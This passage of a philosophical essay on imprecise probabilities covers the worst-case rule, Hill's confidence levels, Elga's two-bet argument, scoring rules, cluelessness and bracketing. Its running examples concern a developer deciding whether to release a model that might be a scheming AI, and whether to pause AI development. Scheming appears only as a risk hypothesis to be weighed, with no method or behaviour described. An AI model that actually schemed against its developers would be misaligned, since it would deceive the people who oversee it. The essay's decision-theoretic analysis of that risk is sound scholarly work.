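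The worst-case rule allows both choices. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so a bet on red has the better worst case. The probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while the probability of "red or yellow" may be as low as 1/3, so the rule favours "blue or yellow".

These choices show that the worst-case rule describes some people's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the behaviour is rational. According to the encyclopedia, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life. Someone who offers you a bet may know something you don't, so it makes sense to avoid bets whose odds they could have manipulated. Some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than most writers on the subject assume.

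Katie Steele points out that these choices can be rational only if your credence really is imprecise. If you had an exact credence but couldn't tell what it was, a single probability function in your range would have to justify both choices, and none does.

### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the worst-case rule a foundation like the one Savage had given expected value. They set out conditions on a person's preferences between options, assuming nothing about credences, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if they had a set of probability functions and followed the worst-case rule.

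Most of the conditions are familiar from expected value theory. For example, you must be able to rank all the options, and an option that is at least as good as another in every possible situation must be at least as good overall. Two of the conditions distinguish this theory from Savage's.

One of them is uncertainty aversion. If you are indifferent between two options, you must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from urn B. If you toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, your chance of winning is 50%, whatever the urn contains. Uncertainty aversion allows you to prefer the coin toss to either bet, because any mix of balls that makes one bet worse makes the other better.

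The other condition, certainty-independence, requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same guaranteed result. The usual independence condition requires the same when both are mixed with any other option, which would rule out a preference for tossing the coin.

Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their theorem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who had recommended minimising the largest expected loss when no prior probabilities are available. The theorem shows that a version of Wald's rule follows from a consistent set of preferences, so using the rule need not be a sign of confusion.

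But the theorem doesn't show that anyone ought to use the worst-case rule. Someone who sees no reason to dislike unknown odds can reject the uncertainty aversion condition. The theorem also derives the credal set from a person's choices, so it doesn't establish whether the evidence supports that set. A developer that withholds every model could satisfy all the conditions with a credal set in which every probability of scheming is close to 1.

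### Should the most pessimistic function decide?

With the range from 0.01 to 0.30, withholding the model avoids an expected loss of 1.8 at the upper end but gives up an expected gain of 5.74 at the lower end. The worst-case rule doesn't take this imbalance into account. Adding any number of well-supported functions near 0.01 wouldn't change its result either, as long as one function at 0.30 remained in the set.

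The decision therefore depends on the exact upper end of the range. The developer withholds the model if the upper probability is 0.24 but releases it with safeguards if it is 0.22. Carr's objection to arbitrary endpoints is more serious here, since such a small difference could decide whether the public gets to use the model.

A defender of the worst-case rule can fairly reply that the credal set includes only functions we have no good reason to dismiss, so the most pessimistic one isn't the wildest fear anyone could have. But that only justifies taking this function into account. The worst-case rule lets it alone determine the decision, even though we have no good reason to dismiss the function at 0.01 either.

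Troffaes compares the rule to a game in which nature chooses the probability function to do you as much harm as possible. The rule would make sense against such an opponent, but nobody looks at the developer's choice and then decides how likely training was to have produced a schemer. A schemer could well oppose the developer, but the −100 already includes the effects of its plans.

### Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

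The philosopher and economist Brian Hill thinks the worst-case rule is too cautious because it uses the same credal set for every decision. Someone who used a range from 0 to 1 for a billion-dollar bet on an unknown urn would have to use it for a one-dollar bet too. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) instead defends the principle that the more is at stake, the more confidence you should have in a belief before relying on it.

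Hill replaces the single credal set with several nested sets. The wider the set, the weaker the beliefs it represents and the more confidently you hold them. The developer might be fairly confident that the probability of scheming is between 0.06 and 0.20, but very confident only that it is between 0.01 and 0.30. A function that Hill calls a cautiousness coefficient then assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes.

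*Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) uses as its motivating case a governor who must decide whether to permit a factory. Experts disagree somewhat about whether its fumes would reach nearby maize fields, but the governor accepts an upper estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the probability and approves the factory. The project collapses, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that pollen will reach other farms is the same as for the fumes, but the benefits and the possible harm are both 1,000 times greater. The governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate.

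Someone who maximises expected value can't treat these projects differently, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 doesn't change the thresholds. Someone following the ordinary worst-case rule can't either, because certainty-independence has the same effect. Hill illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A bet pays 10 million dollars if a ball drawn at random is not red and costs a billion if it is. If the governor relies only on what he knows for certain, the bet's worst expected value is −100,000 dollars, so he refuses it.

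If the payoffs were 1,000 times smaller, the bet's worst expected value would be −$100, and the ordinary worst-case rule would still require him to refuse it. But if he trusts his advisers when less is at stake, the smaller bet's worst expected value is $9,989.90. Hill thinks it is reasonable to accept the smaller bet and refuse the larger one.

In the version of this idea that Hill studies in most detail, an option's stakes are its worst possible consequence, and you evaluate each option by its lowest expected value over the set of probabilities those stakes require. Suppose the developer uses the wide range for options that could lose more than 50 and the narrow range for the rest. Full release could lose 100, so the developer evaluates it with the wide range, which gives −23. Release with safeguards could lose only 20, so the developer evaluates it with the narrow range, which gives 0.8.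 The developer therefore releases the model with safeguards.

If all the payoffs were 1,000 times larger, the developer would have to use the wide range for both kinds of release. Release with safeguards would then be worth −1,800, and the developer would withhold the model. A more cautious developer, which used the wide range for any option that could lose more than 10, would withhold the model even with the original payoffs.

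These two developers have the same beliefs about scheming and differ only in how much confidence they require. Hill argues that ordinary credal sets can't separate a developer's beliefs from its caution. If one developer follows the worst-case rule with a range from 0.06 to 0.20 and another uses 0.01 to 0.30, we can't tell whether the first has better evidence or is less cautious. Walley's model has the same problem if, as Bradley suggested, the weight of the starting opinion may depend on how willing you are to risk being wrong. With Hill's approach, researchers could report what they believe at each level of confidence, and whoever is responsible for the release could decide how much confidence to require.

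Climate scientists already report their findings roughly this way. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) cites estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. Scientists have high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Researchers who study scheming have much less evidence, and they might find it harder to agree on several ranges than on one. But Hill's approach only requires them to rank the ranges by confidence, so they wouldn't have to give each one a numerical weight.

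The approach only partly answers the objection about pessimism. Once the developer has chosen a set, the decision still depends on the worst function in that set, and a small change in the stakes threshold for using the wider set can reverse it. Hill also combines his principle with a rule like maximality instead of the worst-case rule, but a developer who did that would have to accept that several options are often permissible when the stakes are high.

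Another difficulty is that the stakes depend on what counts as one decision. Suppose a developer following the worst-case version has to use the wide range to evaluate a large release with safeguards, and so decides against it. If the developer divided the release into 1,000 small stages, it might evaluate each stage with the narrow range and approve them all. To prevent this, it would have to treat the stages as one plan, but Hill's maxim includes no rule for where one plan ends and the next begins.

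## Elga's two bets: the argument that probabilities must be exact

Maximality permitted all three options in the release decision, which was a single choice. Over two choices, someone can pick a permissible option each time and still end up with less than they could have been sure of getting. Elga (2010) uses a pair of bets in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* to argue that imprecise credences are therefore irrational.

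### Two contracts on one model

Elga's two bets can be about any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. With bet A, you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. With bet B, you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false. Someone offers you A and, as soon as you have decided whether to take it, offers you B. You know all this in advance, you care only about money, and your opinion about the claim stays the same throughout.

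If you take both bets, you gain 5 dollars whether or not it rains. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would take at least one. If you are confident of rain, you might reasonably take only B. But if you refuse both, you get nothing when you could have had 5 dollars for certain.

People with exact credences never refuse both. If p is your credence in the claim, A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and B has an expected value of 25p − 10. So you should refuse A only if p is at least 0.6, and B only if p is at most 0.4.

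Suppose the bets are contracts on whether a certain model is a schemer, and that a future inspection method will settle the question. A trader's credence that it is a schemer runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so each contract's expected value runs from −7.5 to 12.5. Maximality and E-admissibility seem to let her refuse A, because refusing is better on every function that gives scheming a probability above 0.6, and to let her refuse B, because refusing is better on every function that gives it a probability below 0.4. She can therefore end up with nothing, although the two contracts together are worth 5 on every function in her credal set.

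The problem also affects narrower ranges. Suppose the developer whose range was 0.01 to 0.30 is offered two contracts in turn. Contract A loses 80 if the model is a schemer and gains 20 if it isn't, while contract B gains 90 if it is and loses 10 if it isn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 10. But A has a negative expected value if the probability of scheming is above 0.2, and B has a negative expected value if it is below 0.1, so the developer could refuse each contract. Elga points out that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence.

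### Why Elga thinks no repair works

A stricter rule could prevent the double refusal, for example by having you bet as if your credence were the midpoint of your range. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it also seems too thin to support a price of exactly 45 dollars for a ticket that pays 100. The equal-weight Hurwicz rule already faced the same objection.

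In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga adds that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had thought, because Sarah Moss found a case where someone who follows it doesn't bet like anyone with exact credences. To see how this can happen, suppose exactly one of three explanations of a model's behaviour is correct, and three experts each assign 0.8 to a different explanation and 0.1 to the other two. If your credal set contains these three probability functions, each explanation has a midpoint of 0.45. For each explanation, you would therefore pay 44 for a ticket that pays 100 if it is correct, spending 132 in total to get back exactly 100.

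A defender of ranges needs a rule that forbids the trader from refusing both contracts but lets her refuse B when nobody has offered her A. Perhaps her credence should narrow when she acts. If she refuses A, she could discard the functions on which taking it was better. Her range would then run from 0.6 to 0.9, so she would take B. But refusing a contract gives her no evidence about the model. Elga compares narrowing her credence this way to becoming confident of rain because you have put on a poncho.

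The trader could instead keep her beliefs and plan to take B if she refuses A. Or we could say that each refusal is rational by itself but the sequence isn't. Elga objects to both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has just refused A and must decide whether to take B. In the other she is offered only B. Her beliefs and what she stands to gain or lose by taking B are the same in both cases, so Elga thinks that if she may refuse B in one, she may refuse it in the other. Some people would feel guilty about breaking a plan, but Sally wouldn't, and Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

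### A cautious trader who looks ahead

Elga originally thought the worst-case rule, too, allowed refusing both bets. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule against him in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga concedes in his errata that his argument does not refute it.

When the trader is offered A, she must consider what she will do when offered B. If she has taken A, taking B guarantees her 5, while refusing it leaves her with A alone, whose lowest expected value is −7.5, so she will take B. If she has refused A, she will refuse B too and get 0, because B alone could have an expected value of −7.5. Her choice about A is therefore between a certain 5 and a certain 0, and she takes A.

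*Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, by Chandler, proves that the worst-case rule prevents the double refusal for every range if the trader knows her own credences, expects to choose rationally later, and knows that she will remember her first choice and won't change her mind about the claim. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility and maximality still permit it. Suppose the trader thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse B whatever she does about A. B then adds the same expected amount whether or not she takes A, and on the function at 0.9 she does better by refusing A. When she comes to B, she may refuse that too. But even maximality forbids her to refuse A if she expects to take B after accepting A and refuse B after refusing A.

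A defender who adopts the worst-case rule also has to accept that it can make someone prefer to avoid free evidence, as it did with White's coin. Abandoning the rule might not help, since Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise credences under the plausible existing decision theories.

The worst-case rule also prevents the double refusal only if the trader knows that B is coming. If she doesn't, she refuses each contract because of its worst case. Someone with an exact credence would take at least one contract even without a warning, but wouldn't necessarily do better. With a credence of 0.7 that the model is a schemer, they would take only B and lose 10 if it wasn't.

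### Sticking to a plan, or taking a side

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo 2026), a forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, endorses Elga's conclusion. One reader replied that someone who knows both bets are coming has four options: A alone, B alone, both or neither. Taking both bets is better than taking neither whatever happens, so we can rule out taking neither without knowing anything about the claim's probability. The reader added that a rational person who settles on B alone won't change their mind without new information.

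This advice is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer Elga. A trader who refuses A because she thinks B alone is best has good reason to take B. But a trader with a wide range of probabilities may be undecided between taking B alone and taking both bets, and just pick B alone. When B arrives, she can refuse it without changing any judgment, because she never judged B alone to be best. The advice works only if having made a plan gives her a reason to follow it. Some philosophers, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, defend such a view, partly because people who keep their plans often get more of what they want.

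James Joyce thinks that someone whose probability functions disagree needs a decision rule. Moss suggests instead that the person must identify with an exact credence when they act. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, agrees with her that the solution lies in the philosophy of mind and not in a new rule, but notes that she says little about what identifying with a credence involves. If the trader identifies with 0.7, she will refuse A and take B. She could still refuse both by identifying with 0.7 when offered A and 0.3 when offered B. Moss compares such cases to moral dilemmas, where a person torn between two duties might act on one and then the other. The comparison makes it easier to understand why the trader might refuse both, but it doesn't give her a reason to stay with 0.7.

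Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that we can avoid Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credences as a kind of vagueness. On one version of this view, the trader has an exact credence but it is vague which one, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap. If she refuses both contracts, at least one refusal is a mistake whatever her exact credence is, though there may be no fact about which. This also deals with Sally, since it can be equally vague in both of her cases whether she should take B.

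This version can't justify the choices in Ellsberg's urns, which fit no exact credence. A defender who wants to justify them needs a different answer to Elga.

### Is it irrational to refuse both?

Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility, accepted long before Elga's paper that a rational person might refuse both bets. He thought a person need not act on the same probability function in two different decisions. Chandler observes that Elga has no independent argument against this and only asks readers to imagine the case and agree that refusing both bets is irrational.

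The trader never chooses between both contracts and neither. When she decides about A, she can still take B afterwards, and if she refuses A, she can no longer have both by the time she decides about B. So it may seem obvious that nobody should choose an option that is worse than another whatever happens, but that principle doesn't directly apply to either of her decisions.

The trader still misses out on 5 dollars that she knew she could have, so she has probably made some mistake, but the mistake needn't be her imprecise credence. Suppose you can't say whether you prefer a scuba holiday or a safari, and adding 50 dollars to one of them wouldn't settle it. You swap a scuba holiday with 50 dollars of spending money for a safari, then swap the safari for the same scuba holiday without the money. You have handled the swaps badly, but that doesn't mean you should have had an exact rate of exchange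 between the holidays.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele object that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about two holidays that can't be compared to argue that someone with incomplete preferences can still choose rationally over time.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't support setting the probability of scheming by counting goals. He says that people with the same evidence might rationally have different exact credences. Someone who puts the probability of scheming at 0.001, 0.25 or 0.99 will never refuse both bets.

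### What a forced bet reveals

Some people defend exact credences more directly, by arguing that you have to choose something, so your choices must reveal a credence. On a view that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, your credence is the price at which you would be equally willing to take either side of a bet.

In the May 2026 discussion of Bertrand's paradox, a reader asked the post's author to imagine a bet that would pay a billion dollars if superintelligent AI didn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it did. The author would learn the outcome but otherwise be unaffected by it. The reader thought that refusing would be absurd and that anyone who accepted must have an implied probability distribution. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has similarly defended best guesses on the grounds that people have to act, whatever they say about their uncertainty.

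But accepting this bet shows only that your credence in survival is above about 1 in 100 billion, the point where the bet's expected value becomes positive. You would accept it with an exact credence of 0.5, a range from 0.1 to 0.9, or near certainty that everyone will die.

The reader has a good objection to combining a vacuous credence with the worst-case rule. One function in the vacuous set assigns extinction a probability of 1, so the rule would require you to turn down a billion dollars to avoid the risk of losing a cent. But a range that stops slightly above zero avoids this problem.

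Offering someone more bets can reveal more of the bounds on their credence. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a model is a schemer. If your credence is exactly 0.25, you would buy the ticket for less than 25 and sell it for more than 25. If your credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and you follow the worst-case rule, you would buy it below 10, sell it above 90, and do neither in between. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that a person might demand very favourable odds for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, so we learn more by making them name one price for both buying and selling.

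He is right that a gap between the two prices could be due to caution. But forcing people to name a single price doesn't guarantee that that price represents what they believe. The philosopher Mark Kaplan points out that someone who says 0.8 because they have to choose a number may have no reason to choose 0.8.

Real choices reveal even less about a developer's credence. In the release example, a developer that chose safeguards could have been maximising expected value with a credence between the two thresholds, or using minimax regret with a range of credences that spanned both. We can't infer its credence unless we know which rule it followed, and even then we may learn only a bound.

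Philippe Smets built the distinction between believing and betting into his transferable belief model. At the credal level, a person's beliefs can leave much undecided. When they have to act, they use those beliefs to derive probabilities, which Smets calls "pignistic" after the Latin word for a bet.

Suppose the evidence gives 0.1 of its support to the claim that a model is a schemer, 0.1 to the claim that it isn't, and leaves the remaining 0.8 uncommitted. At the credal level, the range for scheming is 0.1 to 0.9. For betting, Smets's method divides the uncommitted support equally between these two possibilities, so the probability of scheming is 0.1 plus 0.4, or 0.5. If we use Carlsmith's four classes instead, it is 0.1 plus a quarter of 0.8, or 0.3. The betting probability therefore depends on how we divide the possibilities, even when the evidence and the range stay the same.

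Smets's model therefore applies the principle of indifference only when people have to bet, not when they form beliefs. A critic of counting can use 0.3 to make a decision without claiming that the evidence supports that number, but should still expect people to ask why they didn't use 0.5.

### Are exact credences more accurate?

Another argument for exact credences is about accuracy. Scoring rules measure how far a credence was from the truth. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between your credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. With a credence of 0.25 that a model is a schemer, you score about 0.56 if it is and 0.06 if it isn't. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means you always expect your own credence to score better than any other.

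Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that gives imprecise credences a single number can be strictly proper, and Miriam Schoenfield published a simpler version in 2017. For example, a credence range from 0.1 to 0.9 that a model is a schemer favours neither answer, so it should presumably get the same score whichever answer is true. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. If the range scores worse than 0.25, 0.5 is certain to be more accurate. If it scores better, the range is certain to be more accurate than 0.5, even about a coin we know to be fair. If the scores are equal, accuracy gives us no reason to use the range.

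Defenders have several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler propose a weaker requirement that a scoring rule for imprecise credences can meet. Ben Levinstein argues that the problem affects only people whose credences are definitely imprecise, not those for whom it is indeterminate which credence they have. Defenders can also say that ranges are meant to represent how much evidence we have, which a measure of accuracy needn't capture. That reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks beliefs should aim only at accuracy. The encyclopedia describes the lack of a strictly proper rule as a serious failing.

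Forecasting tournaments provide more practical evidence. The best forecasters of political events do much better than chance with exact probabilities, and rounding their forecasts makes them less accurate. Suppose events that a forecaster puts at 0.83 happen 83% of the time. Her average Brier score for those events, where lower is better, is 0.1411. Rounding to 0.8 raises it slightly, to 0.142, while replacing every forecast with 0.5 raises it to 0.25. If she reported only that the probability was between 0.5 and 0.95, she would leave out something she knew.

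This is a good reason not to use ranges wider than the evidence requires. But it doesn't show that we should give every question an exact answer, and even the best forecasters may gain nothing from a fourth decimal place. We also can't learn from a tournament that accepts only single numbers whether the forecasters' beliefs were exact. Political forecasters can check their methods against many past events, but we can't check whether people who put the probability of scheming at 0.25 have been more accurate than those who put it at 0.3.

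## Whether to pause AI development: a choice with risks on both sides

In the release decision, the developer could avoid any harm from a schemer by withholding its model. A government deciding whether to pause AI development may have no such safe option. A pause could give researchers time to learn how to detect scheming. But it could also give the lead to less careful developers who ignore the pause, or let unused computing power build up, making progress more sudden when the pause ends.

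Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the choice of whether to pause AI development as an example in a 2025 essay defending imprecise credences. In the example, someone who has heard many considerations on both sides has a credence of 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent catastrophe for humanity. The numbers are only an illustration, and DiGiovanni isn't confident that our beliefs about a pause should be this imprecise.

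### Why caution doesn't settle the matter

Suppose a pause would lower existential risk by one percentage point if it works and raise it by one point if it backfires. If p is the probability that it works, the expected reduction in risk is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 points. As p ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, the expected reduction ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 points. Neither pausing nor not pausing is better across the whole range, so maximality permits both.

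A rule such as "don't do anything that might cause a catastrophe" doesn't help, because it forbids both options. The worst-case rule does pick one, but sometimes for a bad reason. Suppose one expert thinks a pause would raise existential risk from 10% to 11%, and another thinks it would lower the risk from 20% to 19%. The highest risk is 20% without a pause and 19% with one, so the worst-case rule favours pausing. Now suppose the first expert thinks a pause would raise the risk from 20% to 21%, and the second thinks it would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. The highest risk is now 20% without a pause and 21% with one, so the rule favours not pausing. The experts disagree about the pause exactly as much as before, but the recommendation changes because the rule always follows the estimates of whoever is more pessimistic about AI in general.

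The size of the effects matters too. If a pause that works would lower the risk by two points, and one that backfires would still raise it by one, the expected reduction is 3p − 1 points, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.95. Pausing is then better on every function in the set, so maximality requires it. A range that includes 0.5 therefore leaves the choice undecided only if the possible benefits and harms are of similar size.

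### Six thousand more signatures

Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter supporting a pause from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. DiGiovanni imagines someone who treats the signatories' opinion as slight evidence that a pause would help, and then learns that there are now 40,000 signatories.

Suppose the new signatures multiply the odds that a pause would help by 1.05. If the benefits and harms are equal, someone whose credence was exactly 0.5 would now favour pausing. But a range from 0.45 to 0.65 only becomes about 0.46 to 0.66, and maximality still permits both options. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. DiGiovanni defends it by asking what you would have thought if the letter had started with 40,000 signatures. You would presumably have been just as undecided, so it's hard to see why learning about the last 6,000 later should make you favour pausing.

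More evidence could settle the choice, though. Five independent pieces of this strength would raise the lower end of the range above 0.5, and pausing would then be required. Ruling out a pause would take 13 equally strong pieces of opposing evidence, because the upper end of the range is further from 0.5.

DiGiovanni concludes that if the effect of a pause depends partly on things we can't study, studying the things we can may leave us as undecided as before. That is plausible when our range of probabilities that a pause would help is very wide. But if the range is 0.45 to 0.65, a finding 1.22 times as likely if a pause would help as if it would backfire is enough to settle the choice, and research could well produce such a finding.

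### Will models scheme, and would a pause help?

Someone who has little idea whether models will scheme may still have a clear view about whether to pause. Suppose a pause would lower existential risk by five percentage points if the next generation of models would otherwise include schemers, and by one point if it wouldn't. With a credence in schemers of 0.1 to 0.9, the expected reduction runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points, so pausing is better across the whole range.

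Someone with an exact credence about scheming can also be undecided about a pause. Suppose the probability of schemers is exactly 0.25, and a pause affects the risk only if there are schemers. If there are, a pause could lower the risk by up to five percentage points or raise it by up to five, depending on which developers comply. The expected effect then ranges from a 1.25-point reduction to a 1.25-point increase.

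A wide range of probabilities for scheming makes the choice hard only if a pause would help in one case and do harm in the other. For example, if a pause would lower the risk by three percentage points with schemers and raise it by one without them, pausing is better when the probability of schemers is above 0.25. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 includes values on both sides of that threshold. A critic of counting arguments who adopts this range still has to say what a pause would do in each case before concluding whether to pause.

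*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction about the far future. We can be sure that human extinction would be bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. In examples the paper cites from Friederich, reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone make a biological weapon.

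### Malaria nets, wishes and the far future

DiGiovanni's example belongs to a debate about cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two options has the better consequences overall. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished an easy kind from a hard kind. The easy kind arises with acts like helping someone across the road, which slightly changes the timing of many later events and so may change who is born centuries from now. But we have no more reason to expect bad long-term effects from helping than from walking past, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. The hard kind arises when we have specific reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them.

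In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) applies maximality to this problem by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets seem far better because they save lives. But saving lives may change population size, which affects economic growth, new technology, natural resources and wild animals, and each of these could affect the long-term future for better or worse. If some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour the nets and others favour the wishes, maximality permits you to give to either.

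In a 2026 summary, DiGiovanni extends the argument to any choice made for the good of everyone, everywhere and at any time. He calls people who choose on this basis impartial altruists. His argument has three premises.

1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to think through all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
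2. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no such reason.
3. We do understand them too coarsely, not least because many of them have never occurred to us.

He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other.

DiGiovanni rejects the reply that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out because we don't know whether they are good or bad. He argues that this treats ignorance of the balance as knowledge that it is even. Defenders of imprecise credences see the same mistake in treating a coin of unknown bias like a fair one. He adds that thinking of a new consequence should change what we expect of the ones we still haven't thought of, and that nothing guarantees they will stay balanced.

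Another objection is that we can't foresee everything in ordinary life either, yet we aren't clueless about whether to look before crossing a road. DiGiovanni agrees about the road, because he thinks we become clueless only when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in what we don't know. No plausible way of filling in the details makes it safer to cross without looking. But people who try to improve the far future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

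The third premise is the hardest to assess. It requires that, for any pair of actions, the consequences we haven't thought of be so large and unpredictable that they could outweigh every reason we do have for preferring one. A history of reversals supports some humility, but it is weaker evidence that we can't compare any two actions. DiGiovanni's own range for a pause is much less extreme, since a fairly modest piece of evidence would settle whether to pause.

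### Giving no weight to what you can't weigh

Jesse Clifton, whose 10–90% range for AI doom came up earlier, discusses three ways to choose between Mogensen's charities. You could judge which has the better expected consequences overall and give to that one. You could accept that your expectations about the indirect effects range from very bad to very good and apply maximality, which then permits either charity. Or you could give the indirect effects no weight, because they point in different directions and you have no principled way to weigh them. You would then choose on the direct effects alone and give to the malaria charity.

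Clifton proposes giving the indirect effects no weight, which is different from claiming that they cancel out. If they canceled out, one more slight reason to think that nets are good for the long-term future would make the indirect effects favor nets. On his proposal, you would probably set that reason aside with the others. He isn't fully convinced by the idea, but thinks it may explain why some people focus on the near future even though they agree that the far future matters enormously.

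This proposal has an awkward result for a pause, because the reasons we can't weigh are the ones about existential risk, which are why people propose a pause. If we set them aside, the main considerations left are the delay to useful products and the cost to businesses, so we shouldn't pause. A supporter of the proposal could say that we shouldn't accept clear losses for a benefit we can't establish. But existential risk would go from dominating the decision to counting for nothing as soon as we judged that we couldn't weigh it, and Clifton admits that the line between the reasons we can and can't weigh isn't always clear.

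### Bracketing, with numbers

Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé turn this idea into a formal theory called bracketing, which sets aside people, or regions of space and time, instead of reasons. Their example gives Mogensen's charities the following values.

| Donation | Child who needs a net | Child who wants a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
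| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the probability that resources run out is 0.3 if you pay for the wish, and anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if you pay for nets. The wish has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The nets have an expected value of 30 if the probability is 0.2 and −60 if it is 0.8, so neither donation is better under every probability function.

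Bracketing asks who clearly gains or loses. The first child does better with the nets and the second with the wish. For the future, the answer depends on which probability function you use, so you set the future aside. The nets then win by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues start the range for nets at 0.3 instead of 0.2. But the future would then do at least as well with the wish on every function, and their own definition wouldn't set it aside.)

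In the simplest version of the theory, bottom-up bracketing, you compare the options for each person separately and remove everyone for whom the comparison is unclear. This can lead you to choose an option that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal, but you have no idea which. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two men would get nothing under the first. The second option is worth 20 in total and the first only 11, whatever happens. But you can't say which option is better for Ben or for Cal, so you remove both and choose the first option because it is better for Ann.

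Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which compares options using the largest groups for which the comparison is clear, meaning groups that can't grow without making it unclear. Ann, Ben and Cal together are such a group, so the second option correctly comes out ahead. If there are several such groups, an option wins only if it is at least as good for all of them and better for at least one. If an option is better for some groups and worse for others, the theory gives no answer.

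Top-down bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Here, Eli's outcome depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Dee | Eli, if the event happens | Eli, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Eli, so you would choose A because it is better for Dee. It is also unclear whether B or C is better for Eli, so you would choose B over C for the same reason. But C is clearly better for Eli than A, by more than Dee loses, so you would choose C over A, which makes your choices circular.

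Someone with preferences like these may give up value for nothing. Suppose you hold A and someone offers you a slightly worse version of it. If you refuse, you can then swap A for B, and if you refuse that too, you can swap A for C. You can foresee that refusing the first offer would leave you with B, since you would choose B over C. Bracketing ranks the slightly worse version of A above B, so you accept the worse version, even though you could have kept A by refusing every offer.

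Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first discarding any plan that would at some stage have you choose an option worse on every function than another plan you could follow. Taking the slightly worse version of A is such a plan, because C is better. They then apply bracketing only to the plans that remain. They suspect that following this solution may sometimes mean not gathering information that is clearly worth gathering, which would be a serious fault in a rule for deciding about AI.

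They also think that bracketing challenges longtermism, the view that what matters most is how our actions affect the far future. We are usually more clueless about people in the far future, so we will set them aside more often.

Suppose a pause would delay a drug that one dying patient needs this year, so she would clearly be worse off. Everyone else's chances of survival would rise or fall together, depending on whether the pause works, and we can't say which is more likely. Under both versions of bracketing, we should then reject the pause because of her, although billions of lives depend on it. This seems much less reasonable than choosing nets over wishes in the charity case. There, setting the future aside restores a judgment that most people already had, but hardly anyone thinks one patient should determine whether we pause.

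### How strongly does the range favour a pause?

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, used its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) to invite criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. The competition attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three had helped to develop the case for cluelessness, so their verdict is weak evidence that the objections fail.

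Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that maximality gives a single function too much power. Suppose an action's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of torture for a whole group of people. Maximality permits you to do nothing, but it would require you to act if slight new evidence removed the extra nanosecond.

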